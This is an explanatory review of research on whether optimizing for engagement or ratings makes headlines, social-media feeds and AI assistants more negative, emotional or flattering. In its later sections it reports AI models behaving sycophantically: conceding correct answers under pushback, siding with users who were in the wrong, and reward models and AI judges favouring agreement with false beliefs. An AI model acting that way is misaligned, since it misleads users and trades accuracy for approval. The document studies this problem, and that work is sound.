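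The target of the negativity seems to make a large difference. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, examined 43,932 Upworthy headlines for negative language and for language that makes group identities salient. Headlines with negative language alone had a click rate 4.3% higher, those with identity language alone 5.9% higher, and those with both 9.9% higher. Negativity about groups the reader does not belong to raised engagement by 14.1%, whereas negativity about the reader's own groups raised it by only 1.6%. (These figures compare kinds of headline, so they can't be set directly against the 2.3% for each additional word.)

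This is the largest emotional effect reported from the archive, and it resembles amplification more than alarm. A headline that disparages the other side probably appeals to people who already dislike that side. An assistant would do something similar if it joined in when a user complained about their in-laws or another party's voters.

### What happened as the style aged

Upworthy's headlines attracted fewer clicks as the site grew older. In Robertson and colleagues' main model, the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in site age, a much larger effect than that of any emotion. They suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. Other things also changed over those years, including the audience and the site's layout, so novelty may not fully explain the decline.

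An A/B test can easily miss a decline of this kind. It compares versions running at the same time, so a style can keep winning every test while all headlines, including the winners, get fewer clicks than they did a year before.

Upworthy also depended on how Facebook ranked content, which it did not control. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recount in *The evolution of online news headlines* that Upworthy's stories flooded Facebook in 2013, when the feed favoured content that got many clicks. Facebook then began to prioritize other measures, such as comments and time spent, and Upworthy's business faltered. In 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologized for having, as he put it, kind of broken the internet.

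Nickl and colleagues analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades and found that they had become longer and more negative. The change appeared in different countries and in outlets of different political leanings and journalistic quality. They interpret it as a possible case of cultural selection, in which writers copy headlines that have done well without needing to know why. This is close to the mechanism that people fear could push AI assistants towards emotional escalation. But the trend alone cannot show that clicks caused the change, and Nickl and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from it. Headlines may have become more negative because the news got worse, or because editors came to think it had.

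### Nearly four hundred other sites

All the experimental results discussed so far come from one unusual website more than a decade ago. A newer preprint, *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, draws on more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement. Fearful and angry language had no clear average effect either. Emotionally intense language did very slightly better, but the model had more than sixty predictors, so a result that weak could be due to chance.

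This evidence from 398 platforms should count for more than the Upworthy archive in judging the general claim that negativity sells. The archive can show very precisely what worked on Upworthy, but more Upworthy tests would not show whether readers elsewhere behave the same way. Negative wording helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and Upworthy in 2013 may have been one where it helped.

Even with an average effect of zero, the selection pressure remains. A system tuned separately on each site's clicks would become more negative where negativity increased clicks and calmer where it did not. A system that could tell readers apart would adapt to each reader in the same way, as in the earlier example of the anxious users.

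Emotional wording is also only one way to win clicks, and not an especially effective one. On Upworthy, headline length had a larger effect than any emotion. *Reading dies in complexity*, drawing on nearly 9,000 headline experiments from *The Washington Post* in 2021 and 2022, concludes that online news readers prefer simple writing. An optimizer may therefore gain clicks more easily with plain words than with frightening ones.

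The 398-platform study included five preregistered experiments, with 8,369 participants, to find out why platforms differed. In several, participants either imagined looking for credible or entertaining news, or said which they usually looked for. They then rated how likely they would be to read the article behind each headline. One headline, for example, reported calmly on a NASA briefing about a Mars mission, while another had critics slamming a reckless plan amid public anxiety.

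Participants who wanted credible news tended to see negative language as manipulative, which made them less willing to read on, even when the topic was important to society. For those seeking enjoyment, the same language could make a headline more attractive. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* concludes that the goals each platform's audience brings to it explain the differences between platforms better than the sites' content or structure does.

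This explanation is not settled. Participants in the experiments reported what they would read, and people who have just imagined themselves as careful seekers of truth may be more selective in a survey than when browsing on their phones. The field tests recorded real clicks but not what each reader wanted, so applying the experiments' results to the 398 platforms is an inference.

Readers' distrust may also fade. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which readers at first doubted claims introduced by words like "Shocking" but came to believe them over time. If that holds more widely, people could decide not to click on a sensational headline and still come to believe its claim.

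### From headlines to assistants

None of these studies involved an assistant, so everything here about assistants is inference. The most important difference is that a headline competes for a first click, whereas an assistant answers someone who has already asked. A person who describes a headache and asks whether to worry doesn't need to be enticed. They usually want an answer they can trust, so they are more like the readers looking for credible news than those looking for fun. If an assistant answered like a tabloid, they might well find it manipulative, and they might rate it down or stop using it.

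This protection probably has gaps. Some people use chatbots for entertainment or company, and the results for readers seeking enjoyment may apply better to them. In several of the experiments, participants also rated sober and heated headlines in the same session, which makes exaggeration easy to spot. The headache sufferer sees only one answer. If it is an alarming paragraph about tumours, they have no calmer version to compare it with and may not know enough medicine to imagine one.

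Some parts of an assistant do work like headlines. Phone notifications, suggested follow-up questions and closing lines that offer to reveal one more thing all have to get a tap from someone who is doing something else. If a company optimizes these for clicks, the headline evidence applies fairly directly, and it gives little reason to expect them to become more frightening. They seem more likely to become teasing, since Upworthy built its success on headlines that withheld just enough to make people curious.

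The body of a conversation is better compared to reading an article than to clicking on its headline. Jonah Berger, Wendy Moe and David Schweidel studied what keeps people reading, using experiments and records of about 600,000 reading sessions. In an American Marketing Association press release, Schweidel says they found that anxious, exciting and hopeful language encourages people to continue, while sad language discourages it. In the Upworthy headline tests, by contrast, sadness increased clicks and fear reduced them.

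The two results are compatible because opening an article and continuing to read it are different acts. A frightening headline may put people off, but once they have started reading about a danger, uncertainty about how it ends could well keep them reading. A user who asks an assistant about a symptom is already at that second stage, so evidence that fear reduces clicks offers little reassurance about an assistant that a company optimizes for messages sent or time spent. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) similarly warns, based on the study's simulation, that algorithms trained to maximize sustained attention may end up recommending angry and anxious content.

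## Do recommender systems promote emotional content?

Researchers can test that warning on social media by comparing what users see in a feed ranked by engagement with what they would have seen otherwise. Facebook and Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) have ranked posts this way for years. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts and, less strongly, anxious ones. Finding out why is harder, but it matters because some of the possible causes have no counterpart in an assistant.

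### How a feed scores a post

When somebody opens the app, software has to put many candidate posts in order. It first predicts how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. As of April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter predicted ten such actions, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical ranking then combines the predictions into one number:

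$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k\mid u,p).$$

Here *P*(*k* | *u*, *p*) is the predicted probability that user *u* takes action *k* on post *p*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The formula has no term for emotion. An angry post ranks higher only if anger makes people more likely to take an action that has a large weight. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz uses internal documents to report the weights Facebook adopted in early 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment of at least five different words earned 30. Facebook reduced the points when the two people were not close, for example multiplying them by 0.3 for total strangers.

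A hypothetical example shows how such weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of an emoji reaction and a 0.2% chance of a long comment. A post mocking the other political party has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of an angry reaction and a 1% chance of a long comment. If every action counted equally, the photo would score 0.112 and the political post 0.08. With Facebook's weights, the photo scores 0.21 and the political post 0.49. Setting the weight of the angry reaction to zero lowers the political post's score only to 0.34, still above the photo's, because annoyed people also write comments.

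Facebook chose these weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and it used earlier experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. Metz quotes a critic who points out that the document does not mention asking users about the content of the posts.

### Facebook's weight on anger

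Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions is the best-known example of a poorly chosen ranking weight. Drawing on internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that in 2017 the company began to count each of its five newer reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes. It reasoned that a reaction signalled a stronger emotional impression than a like. It cut the value to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September or early October 2020, it set the angry reaction to zero likes and raised love and sad to two.

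Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* correctly points out that Facebook gave extra weight to all the new reactions, though the headline "five points for anger" can suggest that it singled out anger. Users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so the rule gave out roughly 25 times as many points for love. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, so weighting all emotions alike particularly helped some of the worst posts on the site.

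Users could also raise such posts in the ranking by objecting to them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, but the ranking then counted that reaction in the post's favour.

After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users' activity was unaffected. Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, so those changes may explain some of the improvement. The steady activity is unsurprising, because even at a weight of 1.5, angry reactions supplied less than 1% of the points from likes and reactions. The episode shows that a company can sometimes remove a harmful incentive with little loss of user activity, though removing other such incentives may reduce activity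 more.

Facebook could also halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, but this was too weak to demote the highest-scoring posts. The average post scored a few hundred, yet a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. After halving, such a post would still have half a billion, more than enough to reach the top of the feed.

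### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Internal documents show what companies worried about, but they rarely allow a clean comparison between ranked and chronological feeds. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed in random order. On a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely", they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

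This design compares each user's ranked timeline with one built from that same user's choices. It therefore addresses an objection to earlier studies, that people who enjoy outrage may simply follow outraged accounts.

Twitter's ranking showed users tweets whose authors expressed more anger than those in a chronological timeline. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread between users' chronological timelines. Anxiety rose by 0.23 SD and sadness by 0.22 SD, with no detectable difference in happiness. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.75 SD. The share of all tweets that expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents rose from 8.5% to 11.6%.

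These effects are clear, but average anger stayed below "slightly". If "not at all" counts as 0 and "slightly" as 1, it rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Anxiety, the closest measure to alarm, rose about half as much. That rise still contrasts with the Upworthy tests, in which words expressing fear reduced clicks.

Readers' anger rose by 0.27 SD, their anxiety and happiness by 0.12 SD each, and their sadness by 0.09 SD. Their opinion of their political opponents also worsened by 0.17 SD. Milli and colleagues had predicted that anger, anxiety and sadness would fall, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people come back to what makes them feel good. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support.

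People said they wanted the ranked selection of tweets very slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. For political tweets, people's stated preference (what they say they want) therefore differed from their revealed preference (what their behaviour implies they want).

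Like the headline studies, the audit did not assess whether the facts warranted the emotion. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The comparison covers the ranking as a whole, including its preference for popular posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that in feeds recorded in 2023, posts in X's ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Some of the extra anger could therefore come from selecting posts that are already popular with other people, which an assistant does not do.

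### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the same twenty or so tweets. They ranked tweets the user wanted first, tweets the user felt indifferent about next and unwanted tweets last, and kept the top ten. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from the score of any tweet that expressed hostility towards political opponents. Because the preference scores were a full point apart, this penalty mostly broke ties and never pushed a wanted tweet below one the user felt indifferent about.

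| Change from the chronological timeline, in SD | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Anxiety felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
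| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and made readers considerably happier. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to score them.

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences barely reduced attacks on their political opponents, which made up 34% of political tweets under Twitter's ranking and 33% under stated preference. Users rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side, but they did not mind attacks on their opponents. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them a calmer feed that flatters their own side. In the terms used for AI assistants, it would reduce escalation somewhat but introduce something close to sycophancy. The variant with the penalty halved the share of attacks on opponents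 to 17%, and users wanted the tweets it selected no less.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small pool of tweets. It also doesn't show how either timeline would affect time spent, because nobody used them. Real platforms rarely have stated preferences, because few users will answer a survey about every post.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Researchers have to change a feed's ranking while people scroll to learn how it affects them during ordinary use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 participants in the summer before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension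 moved these posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

People rated their feelings at that moment from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. With fewer hostile posts, anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7. With more hostile posts, anger rose by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Calm and excitement did not change, and the surveys did not cover fear or anxiety.

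The emotional effects seem to have passed quickly. In a survey after the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in the emotions participants recalled from their week. The effect on opinions of the other party lasted a little longer. Those opinions were about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale after the reduced feed and about 2.5 degrees colder after the increased one.

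Piccardi and colleagues found that removing hostility from people's feeds on X did not significantly change time spent, sessions, likes or reposts. Likes and reposts did fall, as expected if hostility holds people's attention, so a larger study might find a small effect. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking that promotes politics because people engage with it could thus promote hostility too, even if users don't particularly prefer hostile posts.

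In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised self-reported engagement by 0.14 SD. It had no significant effect on wellbeing or hostility between parties, but it moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

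Posts from political activists were also 27% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from entertainment accounts were 22% more likely, while posts from news organizations were 58% less likely. The study did not measure emotional tone, but the gain for entertainment accounts suggests that ranking by engagement can promote amusing posts as well as angry ones.

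*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest experiment, which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. One ranked posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning higher and posts with insults or moral outrage lower. Others added reliable news or favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and did not change wellbeing. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

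A more constructive feed doesn't necessarily reduce engagement, and on X it increased engagement slightly. But Stray and colleagues also found that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people posted, so a platform that adopted such a ranking everywhere might see larger effects.

Together, the experiments suggest that hostile posts briefly make people angrier. They provide little evidence that a ranking makes its users unhappier overall, at least over weeks or months.

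### Do people share negative news more?

Research on sharing and commenting covers far more posts than these experiments do, but it is observational, and two large studies seem to contradict each other.

In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Joe Watson and colleagues counted the social media posts linking to each of 95,282 articles published between 2019 and 2021 by the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*. After adjusting for other features of the articles, they found that negative ones received 1.91 times as many shares. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, and negativity increased sharing more when the article was about political opponents.

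*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries. About one post in eight was negative. Negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no overall difference in shares. For political news, the gap was 17% for reactions and 18% for comments.

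Part of the explanation may be that the two teams counted different things. Watson and colleagues counted how often people shared articles from news sites to social networks. Talaga and colleagues counted responses to posts that the news organizations had already selected for Facebook. Negativity seems to have most of its influence when people decide whether to bring an article to a social network. Once a link was on Twitter, a negative article gained only 2% more retweets. The teams also defined negativity differently. One used a dictionary of emotional words, and the other trained a classifier that covered negative events as well as negative wording.

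Neither study observed how many people saw each post, which makes both hard to interpret. A post that Facebook shows to fewer people will collect fewer reactions. Facebook began reducing the prominence of political content during the period that Talaga and colleagues studied, so low engagement with negative political posts could reflect its ranking as much as readers' tastes. The 1.91 could likewise be inflated, since a ranking that spreads negative articles gives more people the chance to share them.

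What people share also depends on who will see it. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures than for ordinary users* reviews evidence that negative content spreads more between people with weak ties, while positive content spreads more between people who are close. Watson and colleagues cite an older finding that positive *New York Times* articles were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, which fits this pattern because people presumably email articles to people they know.

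### The ranking, the readers and the writers

A feed can fill with angry posts because its ranking rule favors posts that get the kinds of responses anger provokes, because users pay more attention to angry posts, or because posters have learned to write them. Most studies of feeds measure some mixture of these effects.

The audit by Milli and colleagues gives the best evidence that the ranking rule itself matters. With the same users and the same tweets, ranking by stated preferences instead of Twitter's rule cut the extra anger from 0.47 SD to 0.11 SD. Facebook's experience with the angry reaction also suggests that the ranking rule matters.

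The evidence on attention is more mixed. Metz describes a Facebook memo from November 2018 reporting that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments, and that the same was true for other publishers. But Piccardi and colleagues found no extra engagement with hostile political posts, and Talaga and colleagues found less engagement with negative ones. People do not seem drawn to negativity strongly enough to make every engagement-ranked feed angry.

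Writers appear to adapt to ranking changes. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that after Facebook changed its ranking to favour comments and reshares, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to the company in 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it. A Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that ultimately "you use what works".

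These complaints came from organizations that wanted more reach, and BuzzFeed was losing traffic at the time, but similar complaints came from several countries. If the complaints are accurate, experiments that only reorder existing posts underestimate the effect of ranking, because ranking also influences what people post. Even the chronological timelines in Milli and colleagues' study contained tweets by people who had spent years learning what Twitter rewards.

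An assistant's reward signal is much like the ranking rule, and a developer could easily repeat Facebook's mistake. One who counts every long reply from a user as a good sign will also count three paragraphs from a user who is furious with the answer.

An assistant could be worse than a feed because the model is also the writer. A feed can promote only what somebody has already written. The Polish party had to notice what worked and decide to use it despite its misgivings. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant's writing directly, without anyone making that decision, and can spread a rewarded tone to subjects where no human writer would have thought to use it.

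Findings about readers' behaviour on social media apply only partly to assistants. Somebody who talks to an assistant normally has no audience of other users, so the finding that people share negative articles more has little direct bearing. But assistant users can also linger, reply and come back. Milli and colleagues could test Twitter's ranking only as a whole, so their audit cannot separate the influence of retweets from that of time spent reading. If time spent reading produced most of the extra anger, the replies of an assistant optimized for time spent might well become angrier, but if retweets produced it, they might not become angrier at all.

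## What do user ratings reward?

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer, so it is closer to the stated preferences in Milli and colleagues' Twitter experiment than to clicks or time spent. Ranking tweets by those preferences made feeds less angry but barely reduced attacks on users' political opponents. Similarly, people tend to rate AI answers higher when the answers are positive in tone and take their side. Few studies have looked at alarm specifically, but answers with a negative tone generally lose votes.

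### Early evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) traced part of assistants' tendency to agree with mistaken users to human ratings. They first measured this tendency in five assistants. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

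They then used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's views. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer for Anthropic. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held equal. No single feature changed it by more than about 6%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped, so the raters were rewarding both agreement and accuracy, which conflict only when the user is mistaken.

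To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and scored possible replies with Claude 2's reward model. A persuasive endorsement of the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but they too did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up.

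Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made one model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. This behaviour became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

### Agreement with users who are right

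An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so counting agreeable answers is not enough. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader on HH-RLHF and two other datasets to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

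| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, raters prefer agreement only weakly, and much of that preference comes from cases where the user deserved agreement. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. This weakens the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter.

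The last column matters more for emotional escalation, because people often bring quarrels and grievances to an assistant. Visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken claims of this kind, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and setting matter. Someone trying out chatbots may pick the answer they like, whereas an annotator in a study of values may think harder about which answer is right. Clicking a thumbs-up button is much more like trying out chatbots than annotating for a study.

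Users who seemed closed to disagreement showed a stronger preference for validation. As stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

### Rating advice about one's own life

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on how people rate agreeable advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the narrator of a written dispute in which most people thought the narrator was at fault. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

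In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. It also made them more convinced they were right, by 62% in the imagined dispute and 25% in the real one. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28% and 10%, respectively.

The sycophantic chatbot in the second experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues had tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

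In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it had given the most useful advice. An answer can therefore get a high rating because it made someone feel understood, whether or not it helped.

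People can recognize sycophancy when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters scored chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic versions, a very large difference. They also scored the highly sycophantic chatbots about half a standard deviation higher on excitement, so sycophancy may raise arousal too.

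People may miss sycophancy without such a prompt. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices working on problem-solving tasks rated a sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot about equally helpful and reliable. One participant noticed that only one chatbot warned about mistakes, but thought the way they had phrased their prompts might explain the difference. The novices reported being more engaged in the task with the less sycophantic chatbot, so flattery may not have an advantage in every kind of work.

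### From votes to a reward for agreement

A reward model that learns from votes usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score and assumes that

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that the first wins. By the covariance result, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues work out when votes produce such a reward. They calculate the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, averaged over all such pairings. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, weak optimization will increase sycophancy exactly when this average is positive.

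An average of log-odds can have a different sign from what a simple count of votes suggests. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that it wins 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the votes overall. But the average log-odds is

$$0.9\times 0.41 + 0.1\times(-4.60)\approx -0.09,$$

so the reward slightly favours correction. A few excellent corrections can outweigh a mild general taste for agreement, provided that the model writes them and the raters recognize them.

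Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt and prefer an answer that matches it. Users who give thumbs ratings are rating replies to their own messages. Chatbot Arena voters also write their own prompts, so the large gap there for mistaken moral claims fits the conjecture. But HH-RLHF had the larger gap across all claims, and the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

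Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used the judges' scores to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, either to emphasize or to suppress each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress it. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing some increased inappropriate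 agreement and emphasizing others reduced it.

### Which tones win votes on Arena?

Votes can reward more than agreement, and looking at tone would test for emotional escalation more directly. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, has the data for this. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena turns the votes into a leaderboard that AI companies often cite in their announcements.

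A model could climb the leaderboard because it writes long or attractively formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separated these effects by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma_1z_1+\dots+\gamma_kz_k\big).$$

Here *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the strengths of the two models. Each *z* measures a difference in style between the two answers, and its coefficient γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, *z* is the difference divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words matter much more when the answers are short. Fitting all the terms together shows how strong each model would look if its answers had the same style as its rivals'.

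*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added terms for emoji count and five levels of sentiment. An AI classifier assigned the levels based on the chatbot's tone, regardless of whether the subject was cheerful or grim. The second column of coefficients comes from a version of the analysis that omits length and formatting.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and formatting |
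|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Users were more likely to vote for positive answers and less likely to vote for negative ones, while emojis made almost no difference. The coefficient for length was about eight times the one for a very positive tone, much as headline length outweighed emotion on Upworthy. Adjusting for style and sentiment still changed the rankings. It lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their expressive style, and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7.

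In unadjusted direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues think reflects users who asked for abuse, for example by writing "Roast me". They conclude that voters prefer emotional expression, positive or negative, to a neutral tone. Their figures only partly support this, because neutral answers beat ordinary negative ones 64% of the time.

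None of the five tone levels covers alarm, so a frightening paragraph about brain tumours has no obvious place on the scale. The classifier's instructions define a negative tone as dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated, and a very negative one as angry or sarcastic.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an independent analysis of Arena votes, counts an answer as negative if it is unfavourable, critical or emotionally intense, with "this is a terrible idea" as an example. It allows tastes to vary with the prompt, so the effect of negativity can differ between a request for a roast and a request for medical advice. For a user with average tastes, the estimates imply that a negative answer would beat an otherwise identical neutral one about 42% of the time, and a positive answer would do so about 51% of the time.

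Tentative answers also won only about 45% of the time against answers that were neither tentative nor assertive. This could hurt proportionate advice, which often has to be tentative. An answer like "This is usually harmless, but it might need a doctor if it continues" may lose to a more confident one, whether alarming or reassuring. Since voters also dislike a negative tone, the reassuring answer seems more likely to benefit.

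Users' tastes vary considerably around the average, however. If they follow the bell curve that Caoui assumes, roughly one user in five prefers a negative tone to a neutral one. A model that could recognize those users could earn higher ratings by using a different tone with them.

The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025. The rise is consistent with companies training models to win votes, but they also change their models' personalities for other reasons. Arena's visitors are also unusually technical. Both analyses adjust for differences in strength between models, but neither can rule out that a model's more cheerful answers also tend to be its better ones.

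### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

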